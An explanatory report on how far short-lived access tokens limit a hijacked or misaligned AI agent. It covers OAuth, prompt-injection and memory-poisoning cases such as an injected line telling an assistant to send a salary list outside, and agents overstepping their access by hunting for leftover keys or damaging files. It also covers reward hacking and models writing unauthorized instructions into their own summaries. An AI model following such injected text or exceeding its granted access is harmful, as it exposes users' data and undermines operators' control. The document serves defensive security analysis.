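# How far short-lived credentials protect against a hijacked or misaligned AI agent

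## Credentials, expiry and the ways an agent's access is abused

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling other software, such as to open files, query databases, send mail or run code. Most of that software is behind access control, so the agent needs a credential, which is anything it can present to a service to show that it may act. One kind is an API key, a secret string that usually works until somebody cancels it. Another is an access token, which an issuer, the system that decides whether to grant access, creates for limited use. The token usually records who may do what and until when.

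The usual advice is to make these credentials expire quickly. This advice is older than today's agents, and critics object that expiry does little against an agent that already holds a valid token. Agents also have many tools available to them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

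### How a token works, from issue to renewal

When a user asks an assistant to summarize one file, such as a quarterly report, in an online file service, the assistant commonly gets access through OAuth 2.0, an internet standard for giving one application limited access to another. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) defines four parties: the user, who owns the file; the client, which is the assistant's software; the service that guards the file; and the issuer of the access credential, which may be part of that service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, follows the draft successor, OAuth 2.1. Authorization is optional in MCP, but OAuth is the protocol's primary method when agents need it, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept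 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The assistant sends its first request without a token, and the file service refuses it. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the service should respond with the scope (the actions and resources a credential permits) that the request needs, in this case `files:read`. The assistant's software then opens a browser window at the issuer, where the user logs in and approves the request. The issuer returns a code, which the software exchanges for an access token. The user's password never passes through the assistant. OAuth was created largely to make this possible, because people previously gave their passwords to outside applications and couldn't limit what those applications could access or for how long.

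The token comes with a lifetime, the time from issue to expiry. The example in Hardt's standard is 3,600 seconds, or one hour. The software then attaches the token to every request. The file service must check that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the file. MCP also requires the service to confirm that the issuer made the token for this service and no other. Some tokens are only a reference, which the service uses to look up the details. Others contain the details and are digitally signed. For one common signed format, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard *JSON Web Token (JWT) Profile for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* requires fields for the issuer, the expiry time, the intended service and the subject, who is normally the user when a user gave the approval.

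None of these checks establishes who is presenting the token. The ordinary kind is a bearer token, which Jones and Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, a companion standard on bearer tokens, define as one that any party in possession can use in the same way as any other. Hardt acknowledges that his own document gives the service no way to confirm that the client presenting a token is the one that received it from the issuer. Stricter designs make the client prove that it controls a secret key, so a copy of the token alone is of little use. Jones and Hardt recommend that issuers limit the lifetime of bearer tokens to an hour or less to reduce the impact of a leak.

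When the hour is up, the file service rejects the next request with an error marking the token as invalid. Along with the access token, the issuer can supply a refresh token, a second credential that the software sends only to the issuer. The software uses it to get a new access token, then repeats the request. This renewal usually happens automatically, based on the user's original approval, so the user may not notice it. The new token cannot carry more scope than the user originally granted. Hardt describes refresh tokens as "typically long-lasting", so the standard ties each one to the client that received it and requires that client to authenticate itself if it can.

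A one-hour token can thus belong to a period of access that lasts much longer, and agents make long periods more likely. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, notes that agent tasks may run for extended periods and need more privileges as new information turns up. It also notes that the July 2026 revision of MCP clarifies how clients request refresh tokens and added scope. Suppose the user now wants a typo in the report corrected. The token covers only reading, so the service refuses the edit and identifies the missing scope, `files:write`. The software then requests a new token from the issuer that covers both the old scope and the new one. MCP has the client include the earlier scopes in the request so that it keeps the permissions it needs for other operations. The agent's permissions can therefore grow as the work goes on, even while each token is short-lived.

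### What the file service can and cannot tell

Suppose the assistant reads the quarterly report and then requests a second file, a list of salaries. The service sends it because the token is valid and has the scope `files:read`, and the user is entitled to open the file. The assistant may need the list to check a figure cited in the report, or it may be following an instruction in the report to fetch the list. The service can't tell which, because the request is identical in both cases and doesn't include the user's instruction, the text the model has read or any reasoning that led to the call.

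Scopes are too coarse to fill this gap. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify the task's purpose, the relevant documents, who may receive their contents or how many calls the task should take. It also does not indicate when the task is over, so if the summary takes a minute, an hour-long token remains valid for another fifty-nine. *SoK*, a survey of agent security by Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), gives a similar example in which an agent with permission to read a mailbox can use that same permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links.

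Surapani and colleagues write that a valid token proves that a request comes from a known runtime (the software environment in which the agent operates), but not that the operation fits the current task. A bearer token does not prove even where the request comes from, since a copy works from anywhere. There is no standard way to show that an operation fits the task. In February 2026, Booth and colleagues included the question "How might an agent convey the intent of its actions?" in a NIST request for public advice. Any method would also have to be trustworthy, because a hijacked or misaligned agent may misstate its purpose.

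### Prompt injection and misalignment

Prompt injection is text, placed in material an agent reads, that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. In the running example, someone with access to the quarterly report adds a line telling any AI assistant to collect the salary list and send it to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary, the assistant reads that line with the rest of the report and may act on it. The attacker never touches the assistant or its token. A language model receives the user's request and the file's contents in one stream and has no dependable way of keeping them apart. Developers train models to give priority to genuine instructions, mark untrusted passages as data and run detectors for suspicious text. These measures lower the success rate, but according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), a post by Britain's National Cyber Security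 Centre (NCSC), they all try to impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that "inherently does not distinguish between the two". A hijacked agent is one that an attacker steers in this way while it still runs as the legitimate agent.

A misaligned agent pursues something its user or operator did not want, even with no attacker involved. It may have misread the request, been rewarded for the wrong thing in training, or acquired aims of its own. For example, an assistant with write access might find a report too long to process, delete half of it and summarize the rest, producing the summary the user asked for but damaging the file. Surapani and colleagues cite a survey of reward hacking, which means satisfying a measured objective while defeating the intended one, and infer that an agent's internal objective cannot be relied on to match what its user authorized. Their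 working assumption that language models are unreliable rather than malicious covers the assistant in this example, but largely leaves out an agent that deliberately hides what it is doing. A filter for injected text would not help with either kind of agent, because there is no injected text to find.

### The confused deputy

Computer security had a name for part of this problem, the confused deputy, long before language models. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called a "nearly true story" about events some eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a firm that rented out computer time. In Hardy's account, Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates users' code, kept statistics in a file in its own directory. To let it write there, the staff gave it a license to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to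 receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had the necessary license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources, its own license and the permissions of the user who had started it, and could not indicate which one it was using for a given file. It wrote to the billing file on behalf of a user who could not have done so directly. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority for them in this way, although Hardy leaves open whether this user meant any harm. He considered making the compiler check file names but found that every such rule either missed sensitive files or blocked legitimate requests. He preferred to use capabilities, references that both identify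 a file and carry the permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, the compiler would hold a separate one for its statistics, and it could no longer apply the wrong authority by accident.

Surapani and colleagues apply this idea to agents and describe prompt injection as a way around authorization. In their example, a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and executes the transaction. Every identity check succeeds, even though the message's author, who had no authority over the account, in effect initiated the payment. On this view, the severity of an injection depends on how much authority the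 agent holds when it obeys, and hardly at all on how cleverly the attacker worded the text. They therefore want defenders to ask what untrusted content can cause an agent to do, as well as whether they can block it.

The account reinterprets existing research and is not an experimental result, but it fits hijacking well. As its authors acknowledge, agents differ from Hardy's compiler because a probabilistic model makes the decision and the hostile request arrives inside a document. It is less clear how far the old remedies apply to agents. The NCSC calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", and The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported the agency's view that the traditional fixes do not apply and that prompt injection will remain a "residual risk". Surapani and colleagues are more hopeful about capabilities, which in principle leave no unrelated authority for untrusted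 text to exploit, though they found no agent framework that enforces them end to end. Part of the difficulty is that Hardy's programmers could specify in the compiler's code which authority belonged to which purpose, whereas an agent's model chooses as it runs.

Misalignment fits the account less well, because when an assistant cuts a report in half for reasons of its own, no outsider is using its authority. The two cases are alike only in that the credential was valid and the user did not want it used that way.

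### Theft, leftover credentials and misuse by the holder

Arguments about expiry often fail to distinguish between several kinds of abuse. In a service's records, each kind appears as a permitted request made with a valid credential.

In a theft, someone copies a credential and uses it later. Suppose the assistant's software writes its tokens to a log and an intruder obtains the log. That night, the intruder presents a token to the file service from another computer and downloads whatever its scope allows. The agent has done nothing wrong and need not be running. Jones and Hardt warned against putting tokens in web addresses because of this sort of abuse, since browser histories and server logs tend to preserve those addresses. Because some time passes between the copying and the use, the theft works only if the token is still valid when the intruder presents it.

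A leftover credential is one that still works after the task it was created for has ended, and that an agent or an attacker can find. Say the file service refuses to let the assistant edit the report. The assistant searches the user's computer and finds an API key in the settings of a project that ended months ago, and the key gives full write access to the same service. The assistant may be following injected instructions or an aim of its own, or it may only be trying too hard to finish the task. Agents often run where such credentials are within reach. Under the Model Context Protocol, tools that communicate with the agent through standard input and output, as local tools commonly do, should take their credentials from the surrounding environment instead of using the protocol's OAuth procedure. Surapani and colleagues describe "shadow agents", which no one in the organization has registered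 and which may run on shared keys.

In misuse by the holder, an agent does harm with a credential it was issued, without copying or searching for one. The issuer gave the assistant its token, with the user's approval, to read files. The assistant presents that token from its usual machine, before it expires and within its scope, but uses it to open the salary list because of an instruction in the quarterly report. Both hijacked and misaligned agents can misuse a credential this way.

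A single attack can move from one kind of abuse to another. If an injected instruction gets the assistant to paste its token into a public web page, the hijacking becomes a theft, and anyone who reads the page before the token expires can use the token. An attacker can also hijack an agent to search for leftover credentials, then use the agent's legitimate access to send them out.

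## Why expiry may not stop the agent that holds the token

An intruder who finds a token in an old log may discover that it has expired. An agent that misuses its own token faces no such delay, and some security firms argue that expiry therefore does little against it. Token Security's *Why Short-Lived Credentials Alone Don’t Solve Token Abuse* (2026), a post by a company that sells tools for managing machine access, makes the case for software in general. NHIMG's *Why do short-lived tokens still leave AI agent risk unresolved?*, a guidance page from a group that specializes in non-human identities, makes it for agents. Put together, the argument has four premises:

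1. A thief needs time to copy a token, move it and use it, and a short lifetime cuts into that time.
2. A hijacked agent needs none of this time, because it already holds the token.
3. The agent can do its harm in seconds, well within the token's lifetime.
4. When the token expires, the issuer renews it for the same agent, so the agent's usable time ends only when somebody stops it.

A misaligned agent also holds its token from the start, so everything after the first premise applies to it too. Neither NHIMG nor Token Security proposes abandoning short lifetimes. NHIMG calls token lifetime "only a containment control", and Token Security rates expiring tokens as safer than permanent keys but much less safe than narrow permissions. Token Security has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the premises can be judged on their merits.

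### Why a thief needs time and a hijacked agent does not

Companies that issue tokens say they keep lifetimes short because a thief needs time to use a stolen token. Microsoft, whose Entra ID service issues tokens for organizations, explains that a shorter lifetime limits how long a malicious actor can use a compromised token. *HDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for recording which person authorized an agent's actions, uses expiry to defend against replay, the reuse of a captured token. Its tokens last 24 hours by default, but it recommends lifetimes of minutes for applications that need more security.

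Expiry protects against a stolen token only if the thief is slow. Token Security observes that attackers increasingly take tokens from a program's memory, logs or misconfigured proxies and use them immediately. It considers ten minutes more than enough to steal sensitive data, install a backdoor or create new identities, which let the intruder stay after the token expires. Expiry helps about as little against a thief this fast as it does against a hijacked agent.

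Other defenses do stop a thief who uses a stolen token before it expires. Google Cloud's *Token types* describes an agent token that works only over a connection secured with the agent's own certificate. HDP ties each token to one session. A hijacked agent passes both checks, because its requests come from the right client in the right session. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, which the network company Cloudflare published in August 2026, describes a design that keeps the secret key in the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls. The model never receives the key, so an injected instruction cannot make it leak the key, which a thief would need to use the token. But the model can still request a harmful call, and the harness would supply the proof of identity unless another rule forbade the call.

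Akeyless sells short-lived credentials, but its *Prompt Injection Protection for AI Agents* lists "following bad instructions with otherwise valid permissions" among the things its product does not stop by itself. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported a July 2026 case in which the firm Manifold Security found that any browser extension could take control of Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, by forging a user's click. The assistant then read the user's mail, documents and calendar with access it already had. A shorter token lifetime would have made no difference to this attack, or to one that used injected text instead of a fake click, because the attacker never needed the token.

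### How fast agents act and how long tokens last

Okta's *Are you AI-ready?*, a post by a company that sells identity software, assumes that an agent performs 5,000 operations a minute, against 50 for a typical application. At that rate, an agent could make 75,000 calls before a 15-minute token expired. Okta derived the figure from model providers' rate limits, not from measurements of agents at work. Many kinds of harm need far fewer calls, since one request can delete a database or send a file. Silverlock notes that an agent with a database connection and internet access can read a table and send it out before controls tuned to human activity have finished sampling. According to InfoQ's conference report *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Google's Amanda Walker described agents as an insider-risk problem at machine speed. The comparison fits because a dishonest employee also starts with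 valid credentials.

The main cloud platforms and code hosts issue tokens that last much longer than a few seconds. On Amazon's cloud, AWS, a program can temporarily take on a role, which is a set of permissions. It holds the role for an hour by default and for at least 15 minutes, and administrators can set a role's maximum anywhere from one to 12 hours, according to AWS. Google Cloud allows as little as five minutes for a service account, which belongs to software rather than a person. GitHub, which hosts software projects, issues one-hour tokens to applications that developers connect to it. It also gives each automated job, such as a test run, a separate token that expires when the job finishes. GitLab's *CI/CD job token* describes a token that also works only while its job runs.

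| Token | Shortest | Default | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS, temporary role | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| AWS, session for a standing user account | 15 minutes | 12 hours | 36 hours |
| Google Cloud, service account | 5 minutes | 1 hour | 12 hours |
| Microsoft Entra ID | 10 minutes | 60–90 minutes | 1 day |
| GitHub, connected application | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| GitHub, automated job | Length of job | Length of job | 6 hours on GitHub's machines, 24 hours on the customer's |
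| GitLab, automated job | Length of job | Length of job | Length of job |

Google Cloud also has a token type for agents, which lasts an hour by default. Nobody can revoke that token or a service-account token before it expires, so an operator who notices a hijacking after five minutes has to stop the agent or remove its permissions. In this situation a short lifetime does limit the remaining damage.

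Microsoft may extend a token's lifetime to between 24 and 28 hours when the application and the service it calls both support continuous access evaluation, a feature that revokes the token in near real time after events such as a password change or the disabling of an account. The longer lifetime is reasonable if revocation is fast. But a prompt injection causes neither of those events, so somebody would first have to notice the hijacking and disable the account.

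### The chance that expiry interrupts the harm

A simple model gives a rough estimate of how likely expiry is to stop an agent before it finishes doing harm. Suppose a token lasts *T* seconds and nobody renews it. The agent begins to act against its user at a uniformly random moment in that lifetime, then takes *t* seconds to do the harm, where *t* is at most *T*. Expiry interrupts the harm only if the agent begins in the last *t* seconds, so the probability of interruption is *t*/*T*.

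In one real incident, the harm took nine seconds. The probability that a token expires during those nine seconds is 9/900, or 1%, with a 15-minute token and 0.25% with a one-hour token. With Google Cloud's minimum lifetime of five minutes, it is 3%. An even chance of interruption would require a lifetime of 18 seconds.

Interruption also matters less than it may seem if the agent has already done part of the damage. Suppose the agent deletes records at a steady rate and needs *t* seconds to delete them all. With probability 1 − *t*/*T* it deletes everything. With probability *t*/*T* expiry cuts it off, and on average it has by then deleted half. The expected share of the damage is therefore:

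(1 − *t*/*T*) × 1 + (*t*/*T*) × 1/2 = 1 − *t*/(2*T*)

For damage lasting 103 seconds, the length of another incident, a 15-minute token leaves an expected 94% of the damage done.

| Token lifetime | Chance of interrupting 9 seconds of harm | Chance of interrupting 103 seconds of harm | Expected share of the 103-second damage done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 3% | 34% | 83% |
| 10 minutes | 1.5% | 17% | 91% |
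| 15 minutes | 1% | 11% | 94% |
| 1 hour | 0.25% | 3% | 99% |
| 12 hours | 0.02% | 0.2% | 99.9% |

The token's lifetime would have to fall to 103 seconds to halve the expected damage. With a shorter lifetime, the agent can never finish, and the expected share of the damage is *T*/(2*t*), where *T* is the lifetime and *t* is the time the agent needs to finish. For a one-minute token, that share is 29%.

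Lifetimes this short have drawbacks. An 18-second token would need 200 renewals an hour, and Microsoft warns that even ordinary reductions in token lifetime slow systems down because software must replace tokens more often. NHIMG considers five minutes suitable for a narrow lookup but not for a long workflow or one that waits for a person. If people have to approve the renewals, Surapani and colleagues expect them to tire of the requests and grant broad, lasting permission instead.

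### Where the model fails

Some harm takes a long time because the agent must first search for valuable files, or because a service limits how much it can download at a time. If copying an archive takes six hours and the agent has a single one-hour token, expiry always interrupts the copying, and the expected share copied is about 8%. The third premise is therefore true of many harmful acts but not all, and where it is false, expiry is a strong defense as long as nobody renews the token.

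The chance that expiry interrupts the harm also depends on when the agent turns harmful. If it comes across an injected instruction only in the last minute of a token's life, the chance of interrupting nine seconds of harm rises to 15%. When software requests tokens on demand, the agent probably turns harmful early in a token's life more often than late. In the example of the quarterly report, the assistant gets its token to open the report that contains the injection. It turns harmful within moments of receiving the token, with almost the full hour left, so expiry has practically no chance of interrupting nine seconds of harm.

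Another assumption in the model, that harm stops when the token expires, is often too optimistic. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that a token may already have been used to create another token or start a job that no longer depends on it. A hijacked agent might need one second to order an export of an entire database, and the export could run for hours after the token expires. The relevant *t* is the second it takes to order the export. The same paper accepts that expiry works well when the issuer controls every use of the credential and everything created or started with it.

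*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) makes a stronger case for expiry than the model does. In this design, every permission has its own time limit, which an agent can shorten but not extend when it passes the permission to another agent. An attacker who takes over an agent gets only the permissions that have not yet expired. An assistant hijacked in the third hour of a task would no longer have the access it needed in the first. This is a real gain for agents that accumulate permissions as they work, and the model leaves it out because it covers only one token. The model's arithmetic still applies to each permission that has not expired.

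### Renewal for a hijacked agent

Every calculation so far has left out renewal, which most platforms make easy. GitHub offers a software kit that generates a new installation token whenever the old one expires. Google Cloud notes that its tools often obtain short-lived credentials automatically. Microsoft's refresh tokens work until somebody revokes them or they go unused for 90 days. But Google Cloud's *Create short-lived credentials for multiple service accounts* describes credentials that do not refresh automatically, so a developer who uses them has to arrange for replacements.

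Token Security describes an attacker who breaks into a cloud program that requests a new token every ten minutes, extracts the account credentials behind those requests and begins to request tokens independently. This looks like normal activity to the platform. NHIMG's *Why do short-lived tokens still create security risk?* concludes that defenders need to control who can obtain new tokens, in addition to limiting how long each one lasts. Prompt injection is easier still for the attacker, who doesn't need to extract anything because the agent's own software keeps renewing the token. If the operator notices the hijacking after six hours, the agent will have gone through about two dozen 15-minute tokens, and their short lifetime will not have limited how long it could act.

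Renewal can also be conditional. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends short-lived tokens that renew only when the context allows it. Suppose an issuer checks each renewal and independently refuses a hijacked agent with probability *q* each time. On average, the token has half its lifetime left when the agent is hijacked, and the issuer grants (1 − *q*)/*q* more tokens before refusing one. For a token lifetime *T*, the agent's expected access is therefore *T* × (1/*q* − 1/2). If each check has a one-in-ten chance of catching the agent, it keeps access for an average of nine and a half lifetimes, or about two hours and twenty minutes with 15-minute tokens and nine and a half hours with one-hour tokens. A short lifetime helps here because it makes the checks more frequent.

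A hijacked agent's renewal request looks like any other, so the issuer has no obvious reason to refuse it. Silverlock's design limits access without judging the agent's intentions. It sets the permissions and maximum duration of a task before the agent starts, and removes permissions when the agent touches protected data. Renewal can't restore a removed permission or extend the task past its maximum. In one of Silverlock's examples, a nightly accounting agent has ten minutes in total, however often its software asks for a new token. The fourth premise is false for such a system, because access ends with the task even if nobody notices the hijacking. But the design is still a reference architecture, and existing standards cover only parts of it. It also doesn't address the third premise, since harm that takes nine seconds would normally be done before the first renewal.

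### Instructions that outlast the token

A hijacking can continue after the task ends. Many agents have a memory, where their software saves facts, preferences and notes from one session for use in later ones. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) gives two conditions for an instruction to carry over. The instruction must leave something that outlasts the session, such as a memory, a file or a database entry, and a later session must load that material into the model's context. Some systems load stored material by default, while others load it only when the agent searches for it or opens a file.

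*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) distinguishes a poisoned document or email, which affects the agent again only if the application retrieves it, from poisoned long-term memory, which can affect every later interaction. According to the paper, poisoned memory guarantees that the attack reactivates. It does guarantee that the text reaches the model again, but the model may still not follow it.

Suppose the quarterly report contains a line instructing the assistant to remember a preference for sending the salary list to an outside address whenever the user asks for a summary. The assistant saves this preference on Monday, and its token expires an hour later. Someone then finds the line in the report and deletes it. The next Monday, the user asks for a summary of a different file, and the assistant's software obtains a new token and loads the saved preference. The assistant now opens the salary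 list with a token issued a week after the attack. In terms of the model, the agent had turned before the new token existed, so it can use that token for its whole lifetime, however short the first token's lifetime was.

Researchers have shown that outside content can plant instructions or false information in an agent's memory, although how easily depends on the kind of memory. In *When AI Remembers Too Much*, Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, used an injection to put malicious instructions into the long-term memory of an agent on Amazon's Bedrock service. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that outside content could cause ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save false memories about a user, which could later influence how an agent used its tools. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested two agent systems with four models and found that outside content rarely got an agent to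 overwrite its own trusted files. However, an instruction already in those files could affect the agent's behavior across sessions.

The two studies attacked different stores, which may explain much of the difference. An assistant with memory routinely saves new facts about the user, but rewriting a trusted file is more unusual. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent may save an outside instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original text is gone. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that filtering the new session's prompt does not fix the problem at that stage. NHIMG adds that saved outputs and tasks passed to other agents can also carry harmful instructions forward after the original token is gone.

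An agent can do something similar without an attacker. *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that some of its models had written unauthorized instructions into the summaries that let them continue a long task after their working context was full. OpenAI found 27 such summaries in one training run of an unreleased model, and at least one of the instructions changed later behavior. These models were still in training, and the summaries carried over only within a task, not between a user's separate sessions. Still, a misaligned agent that could write to its own memory in this way would pass its aims on to sessions with new tokens.

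Silverlock's design includes a check before the agent receives any credentials. The system examines restored memory along with the user's request, and if it cannot classify some of the material, it starts the task with reduced permissions or does not start it. The system therefore does not have to recognize every malicious instruction, but it also restricts some harmless tasks.

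## What short lifetimes still protect against

The main token standards recommend short lifetimes mainly as a defense against token theft. They cover little about a token's legitimate holder, so most of their argument holds even though expiry does not stop a hijacked agent. The argument is also stronger for agents than for ordinary software, because agents leave credentials in more places and start and finish more often.

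### The threats that the standards name

The IETF's RFC 6819, *OAuth 2.0 Threat Model and Security Considerations* (Lodderstedt, McGloin and Hunt, 2013), lists replay, leaks and guessing as the threats that a short lifetime counters. A leaked token does less harm if it soon expires, and an attacker has less time to guess a valid one. The suggested lifetimes depend on the risk, from a few minutes for a payment to hours for reading somebody's contacts. The IETF's RFC 9700, *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), similarly says that refresh tokens let an issuer keep its access tokens short-lived and narrow in scope, which limits the damage when one leaks.

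RFC 6819 comes closest to addressing the risk from a token's legitimate holder when it advises issuers to consider how soon a change in the user's permission should take effect. If the user withdraws the assistant's access to her files, but the file service checks only a token's signature, scope and expiry time, the assistant can keep reading them until its token expires. A shorter lifetime makes the withdrawal take effect sooner, but this helps only once the user has decided to withdraw access.

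*Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) is a draft NIST report for US federal agencies and their cloud providers. It responds to incidents in which attackers stole, altered or forged tokens. The introduction describes no case of a hijacked agent, though "misuse" in the title could cover one. The draft sets a baseline lifetime and allows some flexibility where a system can revoke tokens or detect a compromise, so expiry matters most where nobody would otherwise notice the theft. NIST (2026) published the final version, IR 8587, in September with the stated aim of helping organizations "avoid exposing tokens to attackers". The consultancy KPMG noted in its summary of the draft that guidance tailored to AI agents was still to come.

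NIST has since addressed agents directly in *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026. The post warns that agents which carry API keys and bearer tokens across networks and tools create a growing risk of leaks to unauthorized parties, and that many organizations deploy short-lived agents without realizing that the agents' credentials should be short-lived too. Under a separate heading on broad access, it discusses agents that do unintended damage, such as deleting entire datasets. For these it recommends tight scopes and better credential management, because even a strictly limited agent may find "orphaned credentials" and use them to gain more access. NIST therefore expects short lifetimes to help with thieves and leftover credentials, and relies mainly on scope to limit the agent that holds the token. Critics such as Token Security would give lifetimes and scope much the same roles.

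### Copies that nobody knows about

A token can end up in several places without anyone stealing it. Suppose the assistant runs a diagnostic command that prints its computer's settings, including a token. The output goes into the model's context, the assistant's software saves the conversation to a log, and a monitoring service copies the log to another company's servers. The assistant may also save the token in its own notes to use later. NIST reports that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files, logs and Markdown files, which are plain-text files that many agents use for notes and instructions.

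Expiry disables every copy of a credential at once, whether or not anyone has noticed a leak, while an operator cleaning up by hand would have to find each copy. Revocation, the main alternative, depends on somebody noticing the leak. Even then, Wes (2026) points out in *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency*, defenders can revoke a token or disable an account and still leave an attacker with working access elsewhere, because many systems, often with different owners, accept the same token. A signed token carries its own expiry time, so each system can reject it after that time without being notified by the others. A service that has already used the token to open its own session may still keep that session open after the token expires.

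IDPro, a professional association for identity specialists, therefore considers real-time revocation ideal and a well-chosen lifetime necessary for organizations that lack it. Another alternative is to use tokens that work only for a client holding a secret key, which NIST's post recommends as protection against many kinds of theft. These tokens weaken the case for expiry somewhat, but an intruder who controls the computer may be able to copy the key too, or use it on that computer.

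*Dynamic Ephemeral Credentials*, from the industry group IDSA, calls credentials that last minutes to hours the "gold standard". One advantage it gives is that software receives them automatically when it starts, which leaves "no secrets to email or store in configuration management systems". This benefit comes from automatic issuance rather than expiry, but short lifetimes force an organization to automate because pasting a new token into a settings file every 15 minutes is impractical. Automation removes many of the places where an agent or an intruder might find a credential.

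### Credentials that outlive the task

In *Ephemeral Agent Credentialing*, a proposed security pattern, Artis (2026) argues that even 15 minutes is too long: "AI agents live for minutes. Their credentials live for fifteen." Artis describes companies that start a new agent for every click or scheduled job, thousands of times a day. Each agent's credential stays valid after the agent has finished its task and shut down.

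The longer credentials last, the more of them are still valid after their agents have finished. Suppose a company runs 2,000 agents a day, each for three minutes and with its own credential. With 15-minute tokens, each agent leaves behind a token that works for another 12 minutes, so about 17 leftover tokens are valid at any moment. With one-hour tokens, there are about 79. If each agent instead gets an API key that the company cancels after 90 days, the number levels off at around 180,000.

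Expiry protects leftover credentials from agents as well as thieves. An assistant that searches the computer for another way in, hijacked or not, can't use a token that has expired. The protection fails if the assistant can get new credentials, for example with a stored refresh token, or if the leftover credential never expires. Adding expiry dates to permanent keys therefore does more good than cutting one-hour tokens to 15 minutes.

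### How much a shorter lifetime helps against leaks

Taipale and Lainio (2026), in *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation Under Post-Quantum*, offer a simple way to put exposure time into a risk calculation. Their paper is about how to divide a company's services so that one compromised credential endangers as few of them as possible. They suggest a hazard model, which assumes that a compromise is equally likely in every hour that a credential is exposed:

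*p* = 1 − exp(−*r* × *T*)

Here *p* is the probability of compromise, *r* is the rate of compromise and *T* is the exposure window, such as the average time until somebody detects a problem or replaces the credential. The model does not estimate *r*, so the user has to supply it.

If credentials leak at a constant rate, shortening their lifetimes does not make leaks any rarer. Suppose a credential leaks on average once in 1,000 hours. A one-hour token then has a 0.1% chance of leaking before it expires, but an agent that runs all year needs 8,760 of them. The chance that at least one of those tokens leaks is 1 − exp(−8.76), or 99.98%, the same as for a single one-year key.

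Short lifetimes still limit how long a leaked credential is useful. On average, a credential stays secret for *p*/*r* hours of its lifetime, which leaves a thief *T* − *p*/*r* hours to use it. The last column below gives the total over a year of continuous operation, on the pessimistic assumption that the thief starts at once and continues until expiry.

| Lifetime | Chance that a given credential leaks | Hours per year in which a thief has a working credential |
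|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.98% | 7,760 |
| 30 days | 51% | 2,500 |
| 24 hours | 2.4% | 104 |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 4.4 |
| 15 minutes | 0.025% | 1.1 |

Replacing a one-year key with one-hour tokens cuts the time a thief has to use stolen credentials by more than 99.9%. Shortening the tokens to 15 minutes cuts only about three more hours a year. Slower thieves have less time than the table shows, and one who takes a day to find a token in a log gets nothing from any credential that lasts a day or less. But a fast thief may need only minutes, as described in the previous section, and could do serious harm in the 4.4 hours a year that one-hour tokens leave.

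Taipale and Lainio count loss of control over a credential as a compromise, along with theft, so their formula can also describe a hijacking. If the software renews tokens automatically, the exposure window *T* then becomes the time the agent spends at work, however many tokens it uses. At the same rate of 0.001 per hour, an agent that works for eight hours has a 0.8% chance of being hijacked, whether it uses 15-minute tokens or a single eight-hour token.

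### Lifetimes that shrink with delegation

Lifetimes give more protection against hijacking when agents pass work to other agents. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, an agent can use only the permissions that every member of its delegation chain still holds. The last agent in the chain therefore loses a permission as soon as it expires for any member, and a hijacker can use only the permissions that have not expired when the hijacking happens.

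For example, a user allows a planning agent to read invoices until noon and send mail until 10:00. At 9:00 the planning agent starts a second agent, which may read invoices until 9:30 and send mail until 9:10. At 9:20 an attacker hijacks the second agent with instructions injected into an invoice. The attacker can read invoices through it for ten minutes but cannot send mail, even though the planning agent still can.

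This limit depends on two conditions. The second agent must be unable to get new permissions just by asking, or the 9:30 expiry offers little protection. The injection must also not spread to the planning agent, and expiry does nothing to prevent that because it doesn't restrict the text the second agent sends back. If the second agent returns a summary that contains the attacker's instructions and the planning agent follows them, the attacker can also use the planning agent's permissions, including mail until 10:00.

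Macaroons, an earlier form of this idea, are bearer credentials to which a holder can add restrictions that nobody can remove. In tests of the five-plane design's policy engine, delegated authority shrank correctly in every trial, and each decision took less than ten microseconds. The design's guarantees are argued for but not formally proved, and a test with live agents is left to future work.

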